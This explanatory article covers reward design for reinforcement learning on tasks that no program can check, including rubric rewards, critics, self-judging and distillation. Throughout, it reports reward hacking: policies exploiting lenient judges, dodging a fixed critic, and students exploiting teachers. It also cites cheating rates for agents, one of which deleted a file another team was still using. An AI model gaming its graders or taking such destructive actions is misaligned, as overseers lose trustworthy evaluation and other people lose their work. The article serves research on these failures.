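# Rewards for tasks without checkable answers, and detecting reward hacking from disagreement between teachers, reward models and verifiers

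## What is a task without a checkable answer, and who can grade it?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grader gives it a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models, it works best in mathematics and programming, where a short program can do the grading. If the prompt asks for 17 × 24, the program only has to check that the answer is 408.

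Now take a medical question: "I am 34 weeks pregnant, I have had a bad headache since yesterday and my vision is blurry. What can I take for it?" One good answer tells the woman to get her blood pressure measured today, because these symptoms together can mean pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Another tells her to ring her maternity unit now, lists further warning signs and adds that she should avoid ibuprofen. The two answers share few words and only some of their facts. A fluent answer that recommends paracetamol and a dark room could be fatal, yet it might resemble either good answer more than they resemble each other. A program therefore can't grade the answers by looking for a particular string.

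*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that such open-ended tasks are awkward to train on because many different responses can be valid, most succeed only in part, and the user's request leaves the standard of success largely unstated.

### How a score changes a model

The policy is the language model being trained. It generates a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Training changes those probabilities. One widely used training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper.

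The policy first writes several responses to the same prompt, a rollout group. A grader gives each response a reward $r_i$. GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages, numbers that tell training how strongly to raise or lower the probability of each response. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around that average.

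Suppose four responses to the multiplication problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. In the standard version, all the tokens in a response share its advantage, regardless of the quality of individual sentences. The update therefore makes every token of the correct response more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable. A clipping rule keeps each step small. With the settings that Jin and colleagues use, an update stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 28%, or down once it has fallen by 20%.

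Older methods needed a second network to estimate how well the policy should do on a prompt. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, a response's advantage then depends only on how it compares with the others in its group. If all four responses get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them. A grader that adds the same bonus to every response does no harm, because subtracting the group's average removes the bonus. Errors that favor or penalize particular responses do cause harm. If the lone 1 in the example went to a wrong answer, that answer would get the same +1.73. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, says that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

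Thousands of such updates can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as. Trainers often charge a price for that drift, and they measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the current policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. We can estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the current policy, computing the logarithm of each response's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and averaging the results. The divergence is zero when the two models agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Since the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, the logarithm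 splits into a sum over tokens. A token with probability 0.8 under the policy and 0.2 under the reference model adds log 4, or about 1.39.

Training then maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a policy that maximises only a learned reward may exploit the errors in it. Some methods omit the KL term, as *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) does for simplicity and to save memory.

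### Degrees of checkability

Arithmetic and medical advice sit far apart on a scale with a good deal in between.

Tasks with one exact answer are the easiest to grade, but checkers still make mistakes on them. For example, a program that compares strings will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. These errors are mostly due to checkers being too strict, and better software can fix many of them.

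Programming tasks usually come with tests, but these cover only some cases, so a program can pass them all and be wrong on every other case. In another study from the same survey, an automated attacker found a patch that passed despite being known to be incorrect for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Such a patch is an accepted error, meaning a response that the verifier accepts although it fails the intended task. Formal proofs are safer, but a proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem.

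Some questions have a reference answer in free text, such as a paragraph explaining why a reaction speeds up when heated. Simple matching rules often miss correct answers to these questions. On general-science questions, rule-based checkers recognised only 35% to 58% of the correct answers, compared with 86% to 93% in mathematics. Trainers therefore tend to use a language model to compare answers with the reference.

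The pregnancy question has no single reference answer, but a doctor could write down that a good response must urge same-day care, mention blood pressure and not recommend ibuprofen. A list of such criteria, each with a weight, is called a rubric. Checking the criteria is much easier than judging whether the advice is good, but someone has to choose them, and a person or a program has to decide whether a response meets them. Matters of taste are even harder to grade, because two careful readers can disagree about which of two poems is better without either being mistaken. A grader can then do little more than predict which poem people will prefer.

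One task can span several of these degrees. Jin and colleagues trained a model to write small interactive web applications. An application gets a reward of 0 if its format is invalid or its source code is broken, and 0.1 if it fails the check on whether it can run. Only applications that pass these checks are scored against a rubric of functional requirements, for a reward between 0.2 and 1. The checks are fairly objective and take little compute, but they establish only that there is an application to grade. A language model then reads the code and uses the rubric to judge whether the application does what the user wanted.

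### The graders

Five kinds of grader recur in this field. They differ in what they receive and in what they return.

| Grader | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier (a program) | The finished response, with an answer key, tests or a formal statement | Pass or fail, sometimes the share of tests passed |
| Judge (a language model under instructions) | The prompt and the finished response, often with a reference answer or a rubric | A verdict, a score, or a mark for each criterion |
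| Reward model (a model trained to predict quality) | The prompt and the finished response | A score, in some versions with a written assessment |
| Teacher (a model the policy learns to match) | The prompt and the policy's own response up to each token | A probability for every possible next token |
| Self-critique (the policy assessing itself) | The policy's own response, with whatever guidance the trainers add | A score, or comments for use in further training |

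A reward model is the classic way to grade tasks that no program can check. People compare pairs of responses, and the model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the Bradley–Terry form as standard. In this form, the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one response to the other, and a difference of 1 corresponds to about 73%. The score therefore predicts human approval, which is close to quality for the kinds of response people compared but may be nowhere near it for other kinds.

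A teacher returns a judgement at every token, whereas the other graders usually return one per response. A policy trained with a teacher is often called the student.

Papers on rubric rewards routinely use "verifier" to mean a judge, which is a language model giving its opinion. It is convenient to use the word for anything outside the policy that scores a finished response, as long as exact verifiers are distinguished from model-based ones, because their errors can be very different. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report, on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Wrongly accepted answers are the greater worry in training, because a policy gains nothing from a correct answer that the verifier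 rejects, but it can learn to produce more of whatever gets a wrong answer accepted, and some judges accept a response that consists of a single colon.

### When the score and the goal come apart

None of these graders measures exactly what the designers want. Training maximises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the intended quality. Even exact verifiers give only a proxy reward. Wang and colleagues note that checking the final answer ignores the reasoning behind it, so a lucky guess with an invented justification receives the full reward.

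Reward hacking is a rise in the proxy reward while the intended quality falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

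A proxy is hackable if some change in behavior raises the proxy score but lowers the true value. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when cleaned. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher (proxy 1, true value 1) than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2), even though it is worth less to the owner, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces such a reversal. Whether an omission makes a proxy hackable therefore depends on what is left out.

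When the definition covers every policy that acts with some randomness, as language models do, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. By this standard almost every useful reward is hackable, so the definition is a poor guide to which ones will cause trouble. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes this objection and argues for a threshold of true reward below which behaviour counts as hacking. Under its definition, a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This seems closer to what a developer would want to know.

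*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when language models are optimised against an imperfect reward model. It used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, and optimised policies against the proxies. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. In the reinforcement learning runs, the gold score followed $R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants.

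In those experiments, the KL penalty didn't change the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, so it worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, but it suggests that a penalty on drift is useful only to someone who knows roughly where the gold score peaks. They could see the peak because they had built the gold model, but nobody has such a model in a real run on medical questions.

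Developers have not since trained the problem away. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to record how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The margins of error are wide, and the tests measure misbehavior in finished models, not whether a proxy reward and true quality diverge during training. But the lowest rates do show that high rates are not inevitable. Anthropic researchers, who deliberately trained a model on many hackable tasks for *Training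 a misaligned reward seeker*, write that the industry still lacks a general solution.

The first question is what trainers can use in place of the missing answer key for tasks like the pregnancy question. Candidates include written criteria, a teacher's probabilities and the model's own critique. The second is whether trainers can tell that a policy has started to exploit that substitute by noticing that two graders, such as a learned teacher and an external verifier, have stopped agreeing about its responses.

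## How can written criteria stand in for a checkable answer?

Training on a rubric like the one for the pregnancy question requires someone to write the criteria for each prompt, a judge to mark every response against them, and a formula to turn the marks into a reward.

### From criteria to a number

People or language models can write the criteria. Physicians wrote them for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Training needs criteria for many thousands of prompts, so a language model usually writes them, often using a good reference answer.

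The judge then marks each criterion 1 if it holds for the response and 0 if it doesn't. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists the known biases of language-model judges, including favouring longer responses and their own outputs. Narrow yes-or-no questions reduce these biases, but the marks still contain errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared candidate judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, agreed with the majority on 82.9% of marks in medicine and 75.8% in science, and in most of its errors it gave a 1 where the majority gave a 0.

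Mahmoud and colleagues turn the marks into a reward with this formula:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is the judge's mark. Desirable properties have positive weights and faults have negative ones. A response earns the weight of every desirable property it has and of every fault it avoids, and dividing by the total absolute weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1. (In their own datasets all the weights are positive, so the reward is simply the weighted share of criteria met.)

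Suppose the rubric for the pregnancy question has three criteria: the response urges a blood pressure check today (weight 5), lists further warning signs (weight 3) and recommends ibuprofen (weight −2). A response that urges the check, omits the warning signs and does not recommend ibuprofen earns (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. The same response with a recommendation of ibuprofen added earns 0.5.

A response that urges the check, lists the warning signs and recommends ibuprofen earns (5 + 3 + 0)/10 = 0.8. This is higher than the safe response's score, so training would favour it. In a weighted sum, enough good points can offset any fault. In this rubric, the weight on ibuprofen would have to be below −3 for the safe response to score higher.

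For a negative weight, $|w_k|(1-g_k)$ equals $|w_k| + w_k g_k$, so the formula's numerator is the sum of each signed weight times its mark, plus a constant. GRPO's normalisation within the group removes both the constant and the denominator, so only the relative sizes of the weights affect the advantages. A criterion that every response in the group meets, or that every response misses, drops out in the same way, as *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out. If no criterion separates the responses, even a rubric of sensible criteria gives the policy no training signal.

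### Does it work?

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, both working from reference answers. Each criterion had the label Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and GPT-4o-mini judged 16 responses per prompt.

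They compared two ways of combining the criteria. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the marks, using weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for the four labels. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, weighs the criteria itself and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version did best, but the explicit one is easier to inspect because it shows which criterion lowered a response's reward.

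Rubric rewards brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions, compared with a judge that gave one overall score without a rubric. Rubrics written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise".

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench evaluation, so part of the 31% gain could come from the policy learning which answers that judge scores too highly. Mahmoud and colleagues later trained against the same judge and found that its scores kept rising after those of stronger judges had levelled off. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more reliable, since those questions have an answer key.

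A smaller experiment, which trained on 3,500 of HealthBench's own prompts and tested on 1,000 others, helps to show where the benefit comes from:

| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge with a physician's rubric | 34.8% |
| Judge with a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

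Showing the judge a reference answer helped almost as much as giving it a rubric that a model had written without seeing a reference answer. Much of a rubric's value thus seems to come from the expert knowledge it gives a weak judge. The model-written rubrics matched the physicians' rubrics only when the model had a reference answer.

The finer details of the rubrics mattered less. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models are bad at anticipating the faults a policy will commit. Inconsistent wording may also have played a part. One published medical pitfall describes a fault (the response fails to mention the risks of overcorrection), while a science pitfall describes avoiding one (the answer must not make a certain assumption), yet both have a weight of −1. If a judge reads both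 literally, one of them will be scored backwards whichever sign the formula applies. The same science rubric also repeats an apparent error from the question, giving 4 points for explaining how "immulcifiers" (presumably "emulsifiers") affect solubility, and the reward method relies on someone to catch such mistakes.

### Writing better criteria

Some questions are too broad for a precise rubric. A good answer to "explain machine learning" could cover hundreds of things, so the criteria end up either arbitrary or vague. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, therefore rewrite the question first. A model extracts key points from the answers of four stronger models, picks one or two, and constructs a scenario to which those points are the only correct core answer. (The paper calls the stronger models teachers, but the policy never learns from their token probabilities.)

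One user asked what testosterone level is safe in men. Without any key points, a model narrowed this to a question about the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline, and all four sampled responses failed all six criteria. In the QUBRIC version, the reader is a sports doctor whose patient, an Olympic powerlifter, has a reading of 1,450 ng/dL. For 10 of its 13 criteria, at least one response passed and at least one failed.

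A model writes the criteria by comparing a stronger model's response with the policy's and looking for what the policy left out. Each criterion should include the knowledge needed to apply it. "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" is easy to check, whereas "gives a scientifically accurate explanation" requires the judge to know the correct explanation. Judges agreed more on self-contained criteria, with an average Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.72, compared with 0.61 for the others, although the lower figure comes from only 59 of the 5,386 marks. Finally, a filter keeps only the questions that the policy passes 20% to 50% of the time.

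This training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the ArenaHard benchmark's hard prompts from 71.0 to 76.5, but lowered its score by 1.7 points on IFEval, which tests strict compliance with formatting instructions. Rubric training on the original questions lowered the ArenaHard score to 68.6, so a poor match between question and rubric can be worse than no reinforcement learning. Writing criteria from the stronger model's answer alone, without the comparison, gave 71.1, almost no gain.

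QUBRIC assumes that whatever the stronger model included and the policy omitted was worth including. It also relies on the judges. People checked 100 of the marks and agreed with the five judges on 75% to 86% of them, though they could see the judges' labels and reasoning, which may have swayed them. Some judges erred mostly in one direction. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 criteria and wrongly failed none, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 18. The stricter judge looks safer for training, since wrong passes are the errors that a policy can exploit.

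### Letting the criteria change

QUBRIC fixes its rubrics before training, so they can become less useful as the policy changes. Once the policy learns to meet the listed criteria, they no longer distinguish its better responses from its worse ones, and it may develop faults that the rubric doesn't cover. The method in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* rebuilds the rubric at every training step from a stronger model's answers and the policy's current responses.

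Other methods revise the rubric before training. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) describes up to ten rounds of revision, after which the rubric stays fixed. A single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposes the criteria, writes and edits the test responses, and compares them in pairs, so a problem that the model overlooks can survive every round. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) adds outside information by training the rubric writer on human preferences. Agents trained on this writer's rubrics wrote better research reports than agents trained on a general human-written rubric or on rubrics written by GPT-5.

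Changing the rubric and the policy together risks feedback loops, drifting criteria and dependence on the evaluator, according to Shan and Shao's *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). The reward curve alone also no longer shows progress, because a reward of 0.7 late in training may mean a better response than it did at the start if the rubric has become stricter, or a worse one if the rubric has drifted. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly classes changing rubrics as a way to reduce hacking, not to detect it.

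The weights on criteria can adapt even if the criteria stay fixed. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a method from standardised testing that estimates a candidate's ability from how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. One version sets a criterion's difficulty to 1 minus twice its pass rate, so a criterion that 90% of responses meet gets −0.8 and one that 10% meet gets +0.8. Median response lengths under this family of rewards averaged 10.6% to 47.9% below those from ordinary rubric training, depending on the policy. This is encouraging because adding material is an easy way to meet more criteria.

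Combining the marks into one number also discards what the judge found about where a response went wrong. Jin and colleagues kept this information when training a model to write web applications. Their environment traces each unmet requirement to the code that probably caused it. When a response has a negative advantage, the tokens of that code get three times the usual update and related code gets one and a half times. When the advantage is positive, the suspect code keeps its normal weight and everything else gets 1.2 times that weight, so training reinforces a bug less than the working code around it. The full method raised the pass rate on the benchmark MiniAppBench by 14.4 points, to 41.25%. A model finds the cause of each failure by reading the code, so a wrong diagnosis misplaces these weights.

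### A critic that looks for one failure

A response that must meet every criterion is correct only if its worst mark is a pass. There is then no need to mark the whole list, as long as something can find the criterion most likely to fail. RLAC, the method of Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, trains a second language model, the critic, to do this. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi_c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,c)\right]$$

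where the policy $\pi$ writes a response $a$ to the prompt $s$, the critic $\pi_c$ names a criterion $c$, and an external validator returns $R = 1$ if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. In the ibuprofen example, a critic that named the dangerous recommendation would bring the reward down to 0, regardless of how many warning signs the response listed.

For biographies, the critic picks out a claim as probably false and the validator checks it against Wikipedia. The critic wins if the claim is false, and the policy wins if it is true. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains both models on the outcome by making winning outputs more probable relative to losing ones. After training with RLAC, 88.9% of the claims in an 8-billion-parameter model's eight-sentence biographies were correct. RLAC needed 77,000 checks, while a method that checked every claim needed 439,000 and reached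 86.7%. On programming tasks, where the critic proposes test cases, the average score across benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 53.2 for one base model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another.

Wu and colleagues also tested the method with parts of the system removed. When the validator returned random labels, accuracy fell to 60.7%, slightly below the untrained 4-billion-parameter model's 61.9%. When they froze the critic, accuracy reached 82.5%, higher than the full method's 81.7%, but the policy got there by saying less. It stated 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the full method raised the number to 21.6. A policy that faces a fixed critic can learn to avoid its questions, and measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

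RLAC still depends on a validator that can check the point the critic raises. A validator can check a birth date against Wikipedia or a test case by running the program, but neither method can determine whether a reply was reassuring enough for a frightened patient. RLAC also assumes that the critic keeps finding the important failures, because the policy loses no reward for an error the critic never names.

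### When the policy is also the judge

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, describes training on hard-to-verify tasks without conventional reward models, which return only a score. DeepSeek instead prepared rubric-guided training data and used a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons in text before it scores a response. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing.

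The argument for this design is that a model can use its full reasoning ability when it grades, so a small, varied set of human annotations is enough. A judge that improves with the policy also avoids a problem with fixed reward models, whose training data resemble the policy's outputs less and less as the policy changes. DeepSeek reports "highly robust scoring", but its description of the method includes no comparison with an independent judge. The method assumes that the human annotations are enough to keep the grading accurate. If they aren't, whatever misleads the model when it writes could also mislead it when it grades, which is a risk with all self-critique.

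### Changing the task until a program can check it

The remaining option is to change the task instead of the grader. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses existing preference data, where each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response. The policy sees both responses in random order, reasons about which is better, and answers A or B. A program then checks the letter.

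A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model trained this way averaged 40.76 across seven benchmarks, 3.29 points above the 37.47 it reached after training with a reward model. Nearly half of that gain came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0. The gain was 2.30 points for a smaller reasoning model and only 0.50 for a model without built-in reasoning. The extra preference data alone can't explain the result, since DPO on the same pairs brought the 14-billion-parameter model only to 33.77.

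The program checks whether the policy agrees with the preference label, so it rewards the policy for matching any bias in the labels. The method also assumes that practice in choosing between responses makes a model better at writing them. The results support this for reasoning models, but the policy's responses became very short when it was trained only on multiple-choice questions. Restoring their length required a small amount of ordinary training with a reward model, so the method did not fully replace the learned grader.

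Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, use a game to create a checkable answer. In their general method, reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR), players must infer a hidden fact, recorded by the training program, from one another's work. In their main example, SpyRL, five copies of a model summarise a document, but one of them, the spy, receives it with 20% of the text masked. All five then read the summaries and vote on who the spy was.

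A voter earns 1 for naming the spy and 0 otherwise, which a program can check exactly. The writers' rewards depend on the votes they receive. Let $m_u$ be the spy's votes, $m_j$ those of ordinary player $j$, $\bar{m}$ the ordinary players' average and $n$ their number:

$$r_{\text{spy}} = -\beta\,(m_u - \bar{m}), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{n}(m_u - \bar{m}) - \lambda\,(m_j - \bar{m})$$

The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of the two effects. If both equal 1, the spy gets three votes and one ordinary player gets two, then the four ordinary players average 0.5 votes. The spy earns −2.5, the ordinary player with two votes earns −0.875 and the other three earn 1.125 each, for a total of zero. Training then subtracts each role's typical reward, because the spy's handicap would otherwise look like bad writing. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 41.4% on seven reasoning benchmarks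 before training, 37.5% after training without this correction and 50.4% after training with it.

Votes tracked quality in 100 games each of summarisation and story writing, where players who drew more votes also ranked lower with GPT-4o as the judge. In a blind comparison on 400 writing prompts, human readers preferred SpyRL's output to the untrained model's in 80% of cases on one benchmark and 85% on the other. SpyRL roughly tied with a model trained on rubric rewards judged by GPT-4o, winning 48.9% and 48.2% of comparisons. Training the rubric model cost about $900 in judging fees, while SpyRL had no outside judging costs.

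However, the game is only partly self-verifiable, because only the voters' reward is exact. The writers' reward depends on what other copies of the model judge suspicious, and the paper's pseudocode labels it "non-verifiable". The method therefore assumes that missing information makes the work worse and that the voters will detect this. The voters need continued training to do so. When they were frozen, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose only from 68.2% to 72.3%, compared with 79.5% for the full game. The game also cannot correct a mistake that all five players make, such as the claim that ibuprofen is safe in late pregnancy, because the mistake draws suspicion to none of them.

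## How can a teacher's token probabilities serve as a reward?

Rubrics, critics and votes mostly produce one score for a whole response, whereas a teacher gives one for each token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response, the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's probabilities must be worth copying, but the method doesn't need an answer key.

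### From a divergence to a reward

Older forms of distillation train the student on text that the teacher wrote. The student then practises in situations the teacher gets into, which may differ from those the student gets into itself. *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose positions a beginner rarely reaches. Training on the student's own responses avoids this mismatch.

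Let $h$ be the prompt plus the tokens written so far, $a$ a possible next token, $\pi$ the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. The KL divergence that measures drift from a reference model can also measure how far the student is from the teacher at this point:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\,\big[\log \pi(a \mid h) - \log \pi_T(a \mid h)\big]$$

This is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the student's tokens. (The forward version averages over the teacher's.) Splitting the bracket gives

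$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_T(a \mid h)\big] - \mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the student spreads its probability. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising the teacher's log-probability plus the student's entropy. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, accordingly treat the teacher as an implicit reward model that gives each token a reward of $\log \pi_T(a \mid h)$. Without the entropy term, the best student would always pick the teacher's single most probable token. With it, the best student reproduces the teacher's whole distribution.

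To get the update, we differentiate with respect to the student's parameters $\theta$. The product rule gives two terms, but one of them is just the total change in the student's probabilities, which is zero because they always sum to 1. This leaves

$$-\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A(h,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid h)\big], \qquad A(h,a) = \log \pi_T(a \mid h) - \log \pi(a \mid h)$$

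which is an ordinary reinforcement learning update with $A$ as the advantage. Code that already penalises drift from a reference model needs almost no changes. As Thinking Machines points out, replacing the reference model with the teacher can be a one-line edit.

Suppose the student has begun its answer to the pregnancy question with "For the headache you can take", and that the next token has these probabilities:

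| Next token | Student | Teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ibuprofen | 0.50 | 0.05 | log(0.05/0.50) = −2.30 |
| paracetamol | 0.40 | 0.60 | log(0.60/0.40) = +0.41 |
| anything else | 0.10 | 0.35 | log(0.35/0.10) = +1.25 |

Training sharply lowers the probability of "ibuprofen" if the student writes it, and slightly raises the probability of "paracetamol" if the student writes that instead. The average advantage, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.86, which is the negative of the divergence. It reaches zero only when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities.

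The example also has a weakness: a good answer sends the woman to have her blood pressure measured, but after "you can take", the most sensible continuation is still the name of a drug. The mistake came several tokens earlier. Thinking Machines shows a real case in which the student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as arithmetic, when the answer is zero because they melt. The teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the earlier tokens. The usual update also ignores a token's effect on later rewards, but Thinking Machines found no improvement when it included those effects.

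### What a good teacher can add

On-policy distillation takes little compute when a strong teacher already exists. Thinking Machines reprints figures from Qwen3's developers showing that reinforcement learning took a small model to 67.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, though the larger teacher had to be trained first.

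It is less clear whether the student learns anything new. Cui and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on mathematics, and its accuracy on recent AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. But when they let the original student try each problem up to 1,024 times, they found no problem that only the trained student could solve, so distillation had just made correct answers more frequent. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, by contrast, gives two conditions for success: the teacher must have capabilities the student hasn't met in training, and the two models must have compatible patterns of thinking. These findings may be consistent, because the teachers in Cui and colleagues' successful runs were further-trained versions of the original student and may have had little new to pass on.

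Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a low divergence always means behaviour that is desirable from the teacher's point of view. But a teacher can give high probability to bad text, and Cui and colleagues describe a student that exploited this.

### The same model as its own teacher

A stronger teacher isn't always available, least of all to a company training the best model in its field. A self-teacher is the same model as the student, but extra information in its prompt gives it an advantage.

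Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The student answers a question $x$, and the environment returns feedback $f$, such as an error message. The same model then receives the question, the feedback and the student's original response, and computes the probability of each token again. It writes nothing new, so this costs one extra pass through the text. The advantage at position $t$ is

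$$A_t(a) = \log \pi(a \mid x, f, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(a \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response up to that point. It measures how much the feedback changes the model's opinion of each token. In one example, a user asks for a function returning all numbers from 1 to $n$, the student writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The probabilities fall mainly around the mistake and hardly change elsewhere, although the feedback contains no corrected code.

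Two details keep training stable. Gradients flow only through the student, because otherwise training could close the gap between student and self-teacher by teaching the self-teacher to ignore the feedback. The self-teacher's weights also follow the student's slowly, as a running average or a mixture with the initial model.

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response fails, but SDPO can still learn from the error messages. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. When the environment reports only whether a response is right or wrong, SDPO instead gives the self-teacher a successful response from the same rollout group. This version averaged 70.2% across science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

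On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), the method of *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), gives the self-teacher a reference solution. The teacher is prompted to write a new solution after reading the reference, but again it only rescores what the student wrote. The hope is that a model that can follow a worked solution can also recognise good and bad steps in its own attempt.

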